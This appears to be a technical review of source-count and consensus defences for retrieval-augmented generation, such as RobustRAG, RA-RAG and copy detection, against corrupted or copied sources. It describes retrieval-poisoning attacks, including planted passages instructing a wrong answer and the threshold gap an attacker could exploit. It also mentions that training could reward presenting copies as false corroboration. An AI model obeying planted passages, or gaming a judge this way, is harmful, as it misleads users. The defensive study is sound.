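If each source is independently right with probability $p = 0.7$, and nine wrong answers are equally likely, two sources are both right 49% of the time. They give the same wrong answer only 1% of the time, because both must be wrong (9%) and their errors must match (one in nine). When they agree, they are therefore right 98% of the time.

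A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong sources always agree. Both sources are wrong 9% of the time, and the probability that an agreed answer is right drops to 84.5%. Requiring three agreeing sources raises it to 92.7%, which is still lower than the probability with two sources and nine possible errors. A minimum of two sources therefore protects much better against a wrong name or date than against a wrong yes-or-no answer.

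When errors are spread across many wrong answers, agreement is useful even between poor sources. Two sources that are each right only 40% of the time would be right 80% of the time when they agree on one of ten possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, they would be right only 31% of the time when they agree, which is worse than either source alone.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

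- The sources err independently. If one copied the other, their agreement adds nothing.
- Errors are spread evenly. If half of each source's errors are the same popular mistake, the 98% drops to about 95%.
- All questions are equally hard. If the sources are right 90% of the time on half of the yes-or-no questions and 50% on the rest, the 84.5% drops to about 80%.
- The model reads every source correctly, and the system recognises the same answer in different words.

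The formula covers only cases where all the sources agree. To see the downside of a minimum, suppose the system checks three sources, each right 70% of the time, again with nine possible wrong answers. It releases the most common answer if the number of sources giving it meets the minimum, and breaks ties at random.

| Minimum | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
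| 1 | 84.0% | 16.0% | 0% | 84.0% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 2.9% | 18.7% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 0.03% | 65.7% | 99.9% |

For every 100 questions, raising the minimum from one source to two prevents 13.1 wrong answers but loses 5.6 right ones. Raising it from two to three prevents only 2.9 more wrong answers and loses another 44.1 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about 15 times as much harm as a right one does good. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of the three sources always agree, so a system with a minimum of two always answers and is right 78.4% of the time.

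The minimum also becomes less useful if the system consults more sources without raising it. With ten sources and nine possible wrong answers, two or more sources will give the same wrong answer about a third of the time. More sources will usually give the right answer, so the system should compare the counts for competing answers as well as apply the minimum.

### How RobustRAG counts

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed a counting method called RobustRAG to protect against passages planted by an attacker. Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions, but with free text it would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

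1. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups. By default it retrieves ten passages and puts each in its own group.
2. The model answers the question from each group in isolation, with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the group has no relevant information.
3. The system drops the "I don't know" replies and counts the rest. Call this number $n$.
4. It extracts keywords from each remaining reply, mostly names, nouns, numbers and adjectives, along with short phrases made from them. It counts each keyword once per reply, so a passage that repeats a false date 50 times adds only one to that date's count.
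5. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least $\min(\alpha n, \beta)$. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$.
6. The model answers the question again, using only the surviving keywords and not the passages.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for the question about Bong Joon-ho's birth and gets one reply from each. Three replies are "I don't know", four are "1969", two are "He was born in 1969 in Daegu", and one is "1996". Setting aside the "I don't know" replies leaves seven, so the threshold is 1.4 and a keyword must appear in at least two replies to be kept. "1969" appears in six and "Daegu" in two, so the system keeps both and drops "1996", which appears in one. The model then uses the two remaining keywords to answer "1969".

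The threshold falls when fewer passages provide an answer.

| Replies with an answer | Threshold | Replies a keyword needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

If only two passages provide an answer, and one gives 1969 while the other gives 1996, both years are kept, and the model has to choose between them without seeing the passages. If only the passage with the wrong year provides an answer, 1996 is the only year kept. A fixed minimum of two supporting passages would withhold the answer in both cases.

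Xiang and colleagues lower the threshold so that the system doesn't discard every keyword when few passages are useful. This preserves more correct answers, but a single source is enough whenever five or fewer passages provide an answer. The final prompt for short answers also doesn't tell the model it can abstain. RobustRAG is therefore better at preventing one bad passage from outweighing several good ones than at withholding an answer with only one source.

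The system counts passages rather than publishers, so two passages from one page count as two. Reading each passage in isolation also fails on questions that need facts from several, such as when the director of *Parasite* was born. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and applying the method to each.

### What a certificate guarantees

Xiang and colleagues call a result certified against $k'$ corrupted passages if the system's answer would be right no matter what an attacker wrote in those passages, even if the attacker knew exactly how the system worked.

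Suppose the question is multiple choice and the attacker adds one passage to the top ten, which pushes out the passage ranked last. Nine of the original passages remain. If the right option gets six of their votes and another gets three, the attacker's extra vote can't change the winner. If the split is five to four, the extra vote can force a tie, so the result isn't certified. In general, the right option has to lead by more than $k'$ votes for the result to be certified.

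With keywords, the procedure works out which ones the attacker can control. Suppose six of the nine honest passages provide an answer, five with "1969" and one with "1968". If the attacker's passage also provides one, there are seven replies and the threshold is 1.4. "1969" always survives, while a new word such as "1996" never does because only the attacker's reply contains it. "1968" survives if the attacker repeats it, so the procedure runs the last step with and without it and certifies the result only if the model answers correctly both times. If the attacker could control more than about 15 keywords, there are too many combinations to test and the procedure gives no certificate.

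Computing a certificate requires knowing the right answer and which passages are honest. A certificate therefore describes how the method did on a test question, and users can't rely on it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

The falling threshold limits what RobustRAG can guarantee. If only four honest passages provide an answer, the attacker's reply brings the total to five, which sets the threshold at 1 and lets through any word the attacker chooses. The published pseudocode tries only keywords from the honest replies, so it seems to miss this case. If the code behind the results doesn't handle it separately, some of the certified figures may be too high. With the default settings and ten passages, the threshold never exceeds 2, so two corrupted passages can always get a shared word through. Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds protected better against several corrupted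 passages but lost some correct answers when there was no attack.

The table shows their 2024 results on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news. The attack adds one passage with an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The last column is the share of questions certified against any single added passage.

| Model | Ordinary RAG: right, no attack | Ordinary RAG: right, attack | Keyword method: right, no attack | Keyword method: right, attack | Keyword method: certified |
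|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69.0% | 5.0% | 71.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.0% | 1.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.4% | 10.2% | 56.4% | 52.6% | 37.8% |

The method almost eliminated the damage from this attack. When there was no attack, the two small models scored no lower with the method, but GPT-3.5 scored 9 points lower. The certified figures are much lower than the results under attack because they cover the worst passage anyone could write, which may be far worse than the one in the test. All three models are now old, and the tests used only about 100 questions per dataset. With Mistral, the keyword method took about three times as long as ordinary RAG on short questions.

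### Later methods based on consensus

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts by having the model answer from each document in isolation. A second model then compares the answers in pairs and marks those that contradict each other. The system finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions and answers from their full text. If two sets are equally large, it uses the one with documents the search engine ranked higher. For example, if documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent, and so are 1, 2 and 5, it uses the first set.

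Using the full text instead of keywords helps with long answers. The table compares the methods, all using GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, with no attack and with an attacker corrupting the top-ranked document. The biography scores come from a language model that rated each answer out of 100.

| Method | Natural Questions: no attack | Natural Questions: attack | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: attack |
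|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, and did better than RobustRAG in all four columns. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it is probabilistic rather than certain. It holds if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the model that detects contradictions rarely errs, and there are enough documents. The attacker's answer must also contradict the answers from documents the attacker doesn't control.

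*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) needs less computation because it doesn't generate an answer from each passage. It turns small combinations of passages into vectors and looks for a region that contains more than half of these vectors. If only a few passages are corrupt, most combinations contain none of them. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are corrupt, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are corrupt, only 21 are clean. With a fifth of the passages corrupted, the method answered 71% of questions correctly on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, and gave the attacker's answer on 1%. Its guarantee limits how far corrupted passages can shift the meaning of the combined text, so the answer can still be wrong. *RAGSentinel* (2026) later also combined consensus with a guarantee.

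ReliabilityRAG doesn't set a minimum either. If only one document provides an answer, that document is the largest consistent set. If only two do and they contradict each other, the method keeps the one with the higher search rank.

### Giving reliable sources more weight

A plain count gives a national archive and an anonymous blog equal weight. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that gives each source one vote, weighted by the source's estimated reliability. It searches each source's documents separately, so a source with many passages on a subject still gets only one vote.

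RA-RAG estimates each source's reliability without knowing the right answers. It starts by giving all sources equal weight and takes a vote among them on each test question. A source's estimated reliability $w$ is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. With $N$ sources, its new weight is $Nw - 1$. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they stop changing. With ten sources, one that matches the winning answer 80% of the time gets a weight of 7, and one that matches it 20% of the time gets 1.

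One example question asks when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* comes back. Three of the six sources have no answer. Two give November 2018, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and one gives November 2017, with 0.89. Their respective weights are 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the correct answer, November 2017, wins. A fixed minimum of two sources would reject it and return November 2018 instead.

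RA-RAG selects the answer with the most weight but doesn't require a minimum weight. If we treat the three reliabilities as probabilities, with independent errors spread over nine wrong answers, November 2017 has about a 77% chance of being right. An operator who wanted 90% certainty should therefore withhold it, even though it won the weighted vote easily.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, using nine artificial sources. Reliable sources gave true information 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%.

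| Unreliable sources (of 9) | RA-RAG: right | Equal votes: right | RobustRAG: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.7% | 74.0% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 71.7% | 68.6% | 54.0% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| 7 | 55.8% | 32.7% | 20.1% |

Weighting made no difference with one unreliable source but helped a great deal when most were unreliable. RobustRAG probably did worst because it doesn't distinguish between sources. When an artificial source was wrong about a question, it supplied three documents with the same wrong answer, enough to reach RobustRAG's threshold of two.

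RA-RAG can identify two reliable sources among seven unreliable ones because the unreliable sources rarely agree with each other. Each picks one of nine wrong answers at random, so two of them agree only about 10% of the time, while two reliable sources agree about 81% of the time. If the seven unreliable sources repeated the same falsehoods, RA-RAG would probably rate them as the reliable ones. The test therefore shows only that weighting works against sources that make their errors independently.

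Querying every source takes many model calls, so RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable and stops when four have provided an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X, using Google News articles to check their claims. RA-RAG estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to fact-checkers. The estimates were 53.9% against 60.6% for the other politician, and 66.0% against 73.8% for the news account. Fact-checkers had already examined these claims, so they were probably easier to check than most.

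### Right answers lost before the vote

Before RA-RAG counts a source's answer, an automatic scorer rates how well the source's documents support it. The system replaces any answer that scores below a threshold with "I don't know". This step checks each source's answer rather than counting sources, but it determines how many votes there are to count.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on HotpotQA questions as Hwang and colleagues raised the threshold. The last column shows how often the model gave a hallucinated answer when the documents were irrelevant.

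| Support threshold | True documents: right answers | False documents: wrong answers | Irrelevant documents: hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 86.3% | 63.4% | 6.6% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 54.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | 45.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 59.7% | 36.1% | 2.5% |

The lowest threshold halved the hallucinations from irrelevant documents and lowered the share of right answers by 7.5 points. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowered that share by another 19 points and hardly reduced the hallucinations further. The higher threshold stopped more of the answers based on false documents, but it removed right and wrong answers at similar rates. The losses were smaller on the other two datasets. At the highest threshold, right answers fell from 78.6% to 67.7% on Natural Questions and from 96.6% to 84.8% on TriviaQA.

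A minimum source count increases these losses. At the lowest threshold, about 91% of correct HotpotQA answers pass the check when one source is enough. If exactly two sources have a fact and the system requires both, about 83% pass, assuming the check's errors are independent. At the highest threshold, requiring both sources lowers the share from 69% to 48% under the same assumption. Operators who set a minimum should therefore avoid making the check on each source too strict.

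### Looking for more sources only when needed

A system can also search again when the count is low. Weller and colleagues do this when five or fewer passages contain the answer. A language model writes roughly ten other questions that should have the same answer, and the system searches for each one. For example, if someone has vandalised Barack Obama's Wikipedia page to change his birthplace, a search about his mother may find a page with the correct birthplace. The system then takes a vote among the new answers that meet the minimum count.

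They simulated vandalism by replacing the right answer throughout the affected Wikipedia pages. On TriviaQA questions that the model had answered correctly before the vandalism, the method raised accuracy from 13.8% to 33.2% at the highest level of vandalism. Because the method never abstains, it gave wrong answers to the other two thirds of those questions.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, Vinod and Erk (2026) instead search again when support for a claim is unclear. Their system splits a claim into short facts and uses MiniCheck to estimate the probability that a given document supports each one. It accepts facts that score 0.80 or more and rejects those that score 0.25 or less. For each remaining fact, it searches trusted websites, such as those of the World Health Organization and the US National Institutes of Health, and scores the fact again with the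 new text added. If the new evidence conflicts with the original document, the system abstains.

Most facts didn't need a second search. On 300 biomedical claims, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.7% with the extra search and 62.0% without it. This is a modest gain on a small test, but it didn't require finding a second source for every fact.

The weakness is that the system never searches when a bad source clearly supports an answer. The altered passage that gives 1997 as the year of Mount Etna's last eruption would probably score above 0.80, so the system would accept it. With a fixed minimum of two sources, the system would withhold the answer or look for a second source, which might give the right year.

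### Facts with only one source

The biggest drawback of a fixed minimum is that many true facts appear in only one source. A company's accounts may be the only document that gives a division's revenue. A parish register may be the only record of someone's birth, and a single trial may be the only test of a drug in children. With a minimum of two, the system would withhold all of these facts, even if the source is excellent.

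Suppose a system has nine sources, each with a 60% chance of containing the answer to a given question, the figure Hwang and colleagues used in their test. If coverage is independent, at least two sources will have the answer to 99.6% of questions, so requiring two would withhold very few answers. On a more obscure subject, each source might have only a 10% chance of containing the answer. At least one source would then have the answer to 61% of questions, but two or more would have it for only 23%. Requiring two would withhold nearly two thirds of the answers that the sources contain, even if every source were always right.

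Tests on popular subjects therefore underestimate the drawback of a minimum source count. Weller and colleagues used questions about well-known people and places, and say their method will work less well for those that few pages mention. Hwang and colleagues similarly say their reliability estimates are hard to apply to specialist topics, which have few references to compare.

New events have the same problem for a while, because no other source has yet confirmed the first accurate report. When Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on real claims, its verdicts were right for 94.9% and 93.2% of the two politicians' claims, but for only 79.5% of the breaking-news account's posts. They attribute the difference to a shortage of other sources on recent events.

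An operator can reduce these losses by letting a very reliable source count as more than one source. By the earlier calculation, one source that is right 98% of the time is as good as two agreeing sources that are each right 70% of the time. The operator could accept a court's judgment as the only source for what the court decided, but require two news reports if the judgment isn't available. Someone has to decide which sources qualify for which claims, since a company's website is a good source for its address but not for whether its product is safe.

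The system could also release the answer with a note that it rests on one source. Readers would still get the fact and could decide whether to check it. This would be less suitable where software acts on the answer without a person reading it.

### Has anyone tested the minimum directly?

No published experiment seems to have measured how both errors and the share of questions answered change as the minimum rises from one source to two, three and so on. Such a test may exist under another name, since researchers describe similar rules as voting, redundancy or consensus.

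Weller and colleagues' test of their five-passage cutoff comes closest. On Natural Questions with one vandalised article, answers that appeared in more than five passages were right about 65 percentage points more often than the rest. So the count strongly predicts whether an answer is right, at least for popular subjects. Some of the gap probably arises because well-documented subjects are easier, as with AskMSR. They chose the cutoff on separate questions and report the gap only at that value, so their result doesn't show what a higher or lower minimum would do.

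Xiang and colleagues varied RobustRAG's thresholds, but they measured accuracy over all questions and didn't count abstentions. Their threshold also falls when few passages provide an answer, so the results don't show how many right answers a fixed minimum would block.

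## When do several sources count as independent?

A minimum source count offers little protection if the sources copied one another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions two false stories that spread across the web: a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second bankruptcy of United Airlines. Either story could probably have met a minimum of two or even ten supporting pages.

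### Tracing a claim to its root

An *evidence root* is the original act of reporting, measuring or recording that a source's support for a claim comes from. Two sources are independent for a claim if their support comes from different roots. Citations that look like separate support but share one root are *false corroboration*.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into instructions for a language model that judges answers. The judge puts two cited pages under one root if one reposts or merely paraphrases the other, if both repeat the same press release, or if both draw on the same dataset. Signs of a shared root include nearly identical wording, the same very specific numbers, and phrases such as "according to AP". Pages have different roots if they are based on separate interviews,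 experiments, measurements or datasets. A round-up of what other outlets report has no root of its own, so the judge counts it under the reports it summarises.

The judge does more than count websites, because search results nearly always come from several. Zhao and colleagues found that almost every answer passes a test that only requires sources from different websites.

Independence has to be judged separately for each claim. If ten newspapers print the same agency report about a fire, they all rely on one original source, but RobustRAG would count all ten because it counts passages. If one of the newspapers also phones the fire service to confirm the number of people injured, it becomes a second independent source for that number, but not for the rest of the story.

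Two outlets that separately interview the same witness are harder to classify. Suppose both report that the car in a crash was blue. Zhao and colleagues' rules treat separate interviews as separate roots, which makes sense for the claim that the witness said "blue", since two reporters are unlikely to misquote someone in the same way. But the claim that the car was blue still depends on one person's memory.

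In an invented example, each witness names the right colour 80% of the time, each outlet reports its interview correctly 95% of the time, and there are nine possible wrong colours. One outlet's report is right about 76% of the time. If a second outlet interviews the same witness and agrees, the chance that the report is right rises to 80%, and further interviews with that witness barely raise it. If the second outlet instead interviews a different witness, whose errors are independent, and the reports agree, the chance is about 99%.

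Two analyses of one dataset have the same problem. If two economists calculate youth unemployment from the same government survey and get the same figure, they probably did the arithmetic correctly. But if the survey missed people with no fixed address, both figures are wrong. The analyses are separate evidence of what the survey shows, but as evidence of the actual unemployment rate they share a root. Zhao and colleagues also put repeated queries of one dataset under one root, but they accept a second analysis that adds its own verification. An economist who compared the survey with payroll records would meet that condition.

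Sources can also cite each other in a circle. Suppose someone adds a date of birth to an online encyclopedia without giving a source. A journalist copies the date into a profile, and an editor later cites the profile in the encyclopedia. Two publishers now give the same date. A system that follows the citation will stop at the profile and treat it as the original source, but the date came from the first edit, which may have had no basis. Only the order of events reveals the circle. The encyclopedia's edit history would show that the date was there before the profile, while a "last updated" date could suggest the opposite.

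A single document can look like several sources too. An annual report may give the same revenue figure in a chart, in the text beside it and in the summary. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers 196 questions about long documents, each with 15 candidate passages and images. For 52% of the questions, two or more candidates supported the same fact.

Sources with different origins may still be unreliable, because a claim can change each time someone passes it on. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, borrows a remedy from hadith science, which Muslim scholars developed to assess reports about the Prophet Muhammad. They kept the full chain of people who had passed on each report, graded each person's reliability, and rated the chain by its least reliable member. Several independent chains could raise a report's rating.

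Raja applied this to 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, treating each source, program or model that handled a claim as a link in the chain. The method set aside every claim that had passed through a link already graded as unacceptable. It worked out the grades less well, recovering three of the four from audits but missing the link with the most faults, which appeared too rarely to be graded. Web pages pose a further problem because they seldom record who passed a claim to whom.

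### What copying does to corroboration

As the previous section calculated, if two independent sources are each right 70% of the time and there are nine equally likely wrong answers, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Copying lowers this figure quickly. Suppose each source is right with probability $p$, there are $m$ possible wrong answers, and the second source copies the first with probability $r$. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

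$$\frac{rp + (1-r)p^2}{r + (1-r)\left(p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{m}\right)}.$$

| How often the second source copies | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| Never | 98.0% |
| 10% of the time | 92.9% |
| 25% | 86.8% |
| 50% | 79.3% |
| Always | 70.0% |

If one source copies another on just 10% of questions, the error rate among agreed answers more than triples, from 2% to about 7%. Independent sources give the same wrong answer to only 1% of questions, but when one copies the other, they share a wrong answer 30% of the time, because the copy repeats every mistake in the original.

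The formula also works when the operator doesn't know whether the second page is a copy. $r$ is then the probability that it is. If the operator estimates that probability at 25%, agreement between the two pages gives 86.8% confidence.

Copying is less harmful if the copier checks the facts. Suppose the second source always starts from the first but catches and omits half of its errors. An answer in both is then right 82% of the time, better than 70% but far below 98%.

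Models don't reliably make these adjustments themselves, as Schuster and colleagues' test with repeated tables showed.

### Inferring copying from shared errors

Many websites copy from others without saying so. A program can look for signs of copying by checking whether sources share unusual mistakes, much as a teacher does when she suspects two students of cheating. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how, with an example of five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source A is right about everyone. Sources D and E copied from C, and E introduced an error of its own.

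| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

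A majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong (Dewitt, Carey and Halevy) because D and E repeat C's errors, giving each error three votes. If the system ignores D and E, the vote is right for everyone except Carey, for whom A, B and C each give a different answer. A has the best record on the other four researchers, so giving it more weight breaks the tie correctly.

To find the copies, the method compares two explanations for each pair of sources: they are independent, or one copies a share $r$ of its facts from the other. Each fact that both sources cover multiplies the odds of copying by a factor. The table gives these factors for $r = 0.5$ and nine possible wrong answers.

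| The two sources give | Factor | If sources are right 70% of the time | If sources are right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | $1-r+\frac{r}{p}$ | 1.21 | 1.03 |
| The same wrong answer | $1-r+\frac{rm}{1-p}$ | 15.5 | 90.5 |
| Different answers | $1-r$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A shared error is stronger evidence of copying than a shared right answer. Two good sources will often both give the right answer even if they are unconnected, but independent sources seldom make the same error. If sources are right 70% of the time, one shared error is as much evidence of copying as about 14 shared right answers.

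C and D share two right answers and three wrong ones, which multiplies the odds of copying by about 5,500. A and B share three right answers and differ on two, which cuts the odds by more than half. If copying and independence seemed equally likely at first, the chance of copying rises above 99.9% for C and D and falls to 31% for A and B.

Copying between very accurate sources is harder to detect because they contain few errors to copy. It also spreads fewer false answers, but it still inflates a source count.

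Some shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than others. Suppose half of each source's errors are the same popular misconception and the rest are spread over eight other wrong answers. Sharing the misconception multiplies the odds of copying by only about 3.8, while sharing one of the rarer errors multiplies them by about 27. A method that treats all errors alike could therefore mistake a common misconception for copying.

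In practice, the correct answers aren't known in advance, so Dong and colleagues alternate between two steps. The program estimates which sources copy, then recounts the votes on each fact with less weight on those sources. It uses the new results to estimate the copying again. A source that copies half of its facts from one other source still gets half a vote when the two agree, because it may have found the fact independently.

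This process could go wrong if the first vote picks wrong answers. In the example, an ordinary majority vote would mark Microsoft Research as wrong for Dewitt and Google as wrong for Halevy. A and B would then appear to share two errors, and the odds that one of them copied would rise about 73-fold. An operator can reduce this risk by starting with questions whose answers are already known.

The conclusions also depend on how much the operator assumes copiers copy. In *Data Fusion*, a later account of the method, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) use a separate accuracy for each source and calculate a 92% chance that A and B are independent. They state a copying rate of 20%, but their arithmetic uses 80%. With 20%, the result would be about 56%, because a source that copies only a little looks much like an independent one.

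The 2015 version can also suggest which source copied. If a source's accuracy on the facts it shares differs greatly from its overall accuracy, it probably took the shared facts from elsewhere. The method assumes that copying between two sources goes only one way, so it doesn't fit an encyclopedia and a newspaper that borrow from each other on different subjects.

All this would be hard for a question-answering system to do while a user waits. Two retrieved pages may share only one relevant claim, which is weak evidence of copying unless the claim is known to be false. The operator would do better to compare whole websites in advance, over thousands of facts, and store the estimated copying rates. These rates may need to vary by subject, since a local newspaper might copy its sports results from an agency but do its own reporting on the town council.

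### How often real answers rest on one root

Zhao and colleagues' full test, Cross-Source Evidence Grounding, has six layers. An answer's score is the number of the first layer it fails, or 7 if it fails none. They applied the test to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. All had already passed the service's own correctness check.

| Layer | What the answer needs | Answers that failed here |
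|---|---|---|
| 1 | A main claim cites a retrieved page on the right subject | 23 |
| 2 | At least two cited sources support the claim | 4 |
| 3 | Their support comes from at least two roots | 85 |
| 4 | The answer acknowledges any conflict between sources | 32 |
| 5 | It keeps the sources' qualifications or, if they conflict, states which source supports which position | 25 |
| 6 | It gives proper weight to the sources' authority, date and consistency | 2 |
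| – | Passed every layer | 85 |

The most common failure was false corroboration. In 33.2% of the answers, the citations looked like separate support but led back to one root. (By coincidence, the same number of answers passed every layer.)

A minimum of two roots is stricter than a minimum of two sources. Of the 256 answers, 229 cited at least two supporting sources, but only 144 had at least two roots. A system that required two roots would have withheld the other 112 (43.8%), even though all of them had passed the correctness check. The audit doesn't measure how many wrong answers the rule would have stopped, because it left out answers that failed that check.

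The data come from one service and are mainly in Chinese, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere. The rate may also be an underestimate, since a judge that reads only the retrieved pages can miss copying that leaves no trace in the text.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to apply the test. On 1,160 constructed examples, it gave the right score 83.9% of the time, compared with 38.3% before training. They used its scores as the only reward for training Qwen3-8B to write better-supported answers. The retrieved pages stayed the same, so Qwen3-8B could only change how it used them. A separate frontier model graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after this training.

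| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (1 to 7) | 2.83 | 4.19 |
| No valid citation for a main claim | 186 | 20 |
| Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| Several sources, one root | 123 | 172 |
| At least two roots | 161 | 316 |
| Passed every layer (included in the row above) | 25 | 50 |

The number of answers with at least two roots nearly doubled, but much of the increase came from more answers citing sources at all. The number of answers with false corroboration also rose, because many answers that had failed at an earlier layer now reached the third. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share with only one root fell from 43% to 35%.

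The fixed pages partly explain why this share didn't fall further. If every page that supports a claim comes from the same original source, no honest answer can pass the third layer. Training could encourage a model to present copies as separate confirmation if the judge doesn't detect that they are copies.

The test measures whether sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true. The reward didn't compare answers with a correct one, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the trained model was right more often. An answer that cites two independent sources can score 7 even if both are wrong, and a true answer with no citation scores 1. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the test alongside a correctness check.

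### Counting groups instead of outputs

A system that groups items by shared origin can count the groups instead of the items. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops such a rule for robots that hand objects to people. Before the robot moves, the system combines three outputs, which come from the person's spoken or written command, the geometry of the scene, and the risk along the robot's path. The geometry and risk outputs use the same scene data, so they form one group, and the command output forms the other.

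Jin and colleagues prove that a system can't determine from the outputs alone which predictions share a source, because two identical predictions could come from two separate photographs or from one photograph processed twice. The system needs a record of where each prediction came from.

The method scores each group by the lowest support that any member gives to an action, then adds the group scores. Suppose the command gives an action 5 points, geometry gives it 4 and risk gives it 3, with geometry and risk in the same group. An ordinary sum is 12, but the grouped total is 5 + 3 = 8. If the system runs the risk model twice more on the same data and gets the same result, the ordinary sum rises to 18 while the grouped total stays at 8.

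A separate check counts the groups. If all three outputs agree with high confidence but come from fewer than three groups, the robot asks a person to confirm the action. Jin and colleagues built 2,400 cases in which all three outputs supported the same wrong action with high confidence. The check found only two groups in every case and triggered a request for confirmation. Without the check, the system approved all 2,400 wrong actions.

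This result follows from the test's design, because the three outputs can never form more than two groups. A minimum of three therefore sends every confident unanimous decision that reaches the check to a person, including the right ones. When Jin and colleagues removed the 2,400 cases, the check made no difference to their main measure of performance. The experiment does show how much the grouping matters, because the system approved the wrong actions when they assigned the same outputs to three separate groups.

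Splitting items that belonged together did more harm than merging items that belonged apart. In a test where half of the groupings were wrong, splitting led to wrong approvals in 4.9% of all cases, and merging in 1.1%. Ignoring the groups altogether led to wrong approvals in 8.8%. An operator who mainly wants to avoid false answers should therefore treat sources as one group when their independence is in doubt.

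However, merging can reduce accuracy. When Jin and colleagues treated all six sets of measurements in a handwriting dataset as one group, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for one model and by 63 for another. In a question-answering system, treating too many sources as one would leave more true answers short of the minimum source count.

Their grouping rule also needs to change before it can work for news. It links any two items that share an origin, then puts all items connected by a chain of links in one group. Suppose two reporters investigate a story separately and a third article summarises both reports. The summary shares an origin with each report, so the rule would put all three in one group and count one source. Zhao and colleagues' approach handles this case better because it counts the two original reports but not the summary.

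### Agreement among answers from the same model

Many systems ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that they are right. This differs from agreement between sources because the answers all come from one model with one set of learned facts, so they can all repeat the same misconception.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often a model's answers to the same multiple-choice medical question all agree but are wrong, using eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, all eight answers agreed 59% of the time, and 100 of these 746 unanimous votes (13.4%) were wrong. If eight independent sources were each right 70% of the time, fewer than 1 in 800 of their unanimous votes would be wrong, even on yes-or-no questions.

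The rate was higher on the other three sets, at 17.7% and 22.3% on two of them and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, which has expert-level questions. A different model of the same size, trained for medical reasoning, was wrong in 6.2% of its unanimous votes on MedQA. All the models in the study are small, so the rates for leading models may be much lower.

Counting votes can't separate right unanimous answers from wrong ones, because all eight votes agree in both cases. Wang and colleagues instead had the system search for evidence against the agreed answer and then ask the model again. On the three easier sets, this changed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. The changes depended on the new evidence, since telling the model to challenge its answer without any new documents changed none of the 746 votes. Even with the evidence, about three quarters or more of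 the wrong answers stayed the same.

They combined this test with a check on whether the model's eight explanations supported one another, and set a cutoff to keep the error rate at or below 15%. The system then answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. By these figures, it withheld about four right answers for every wrong one, which makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good.

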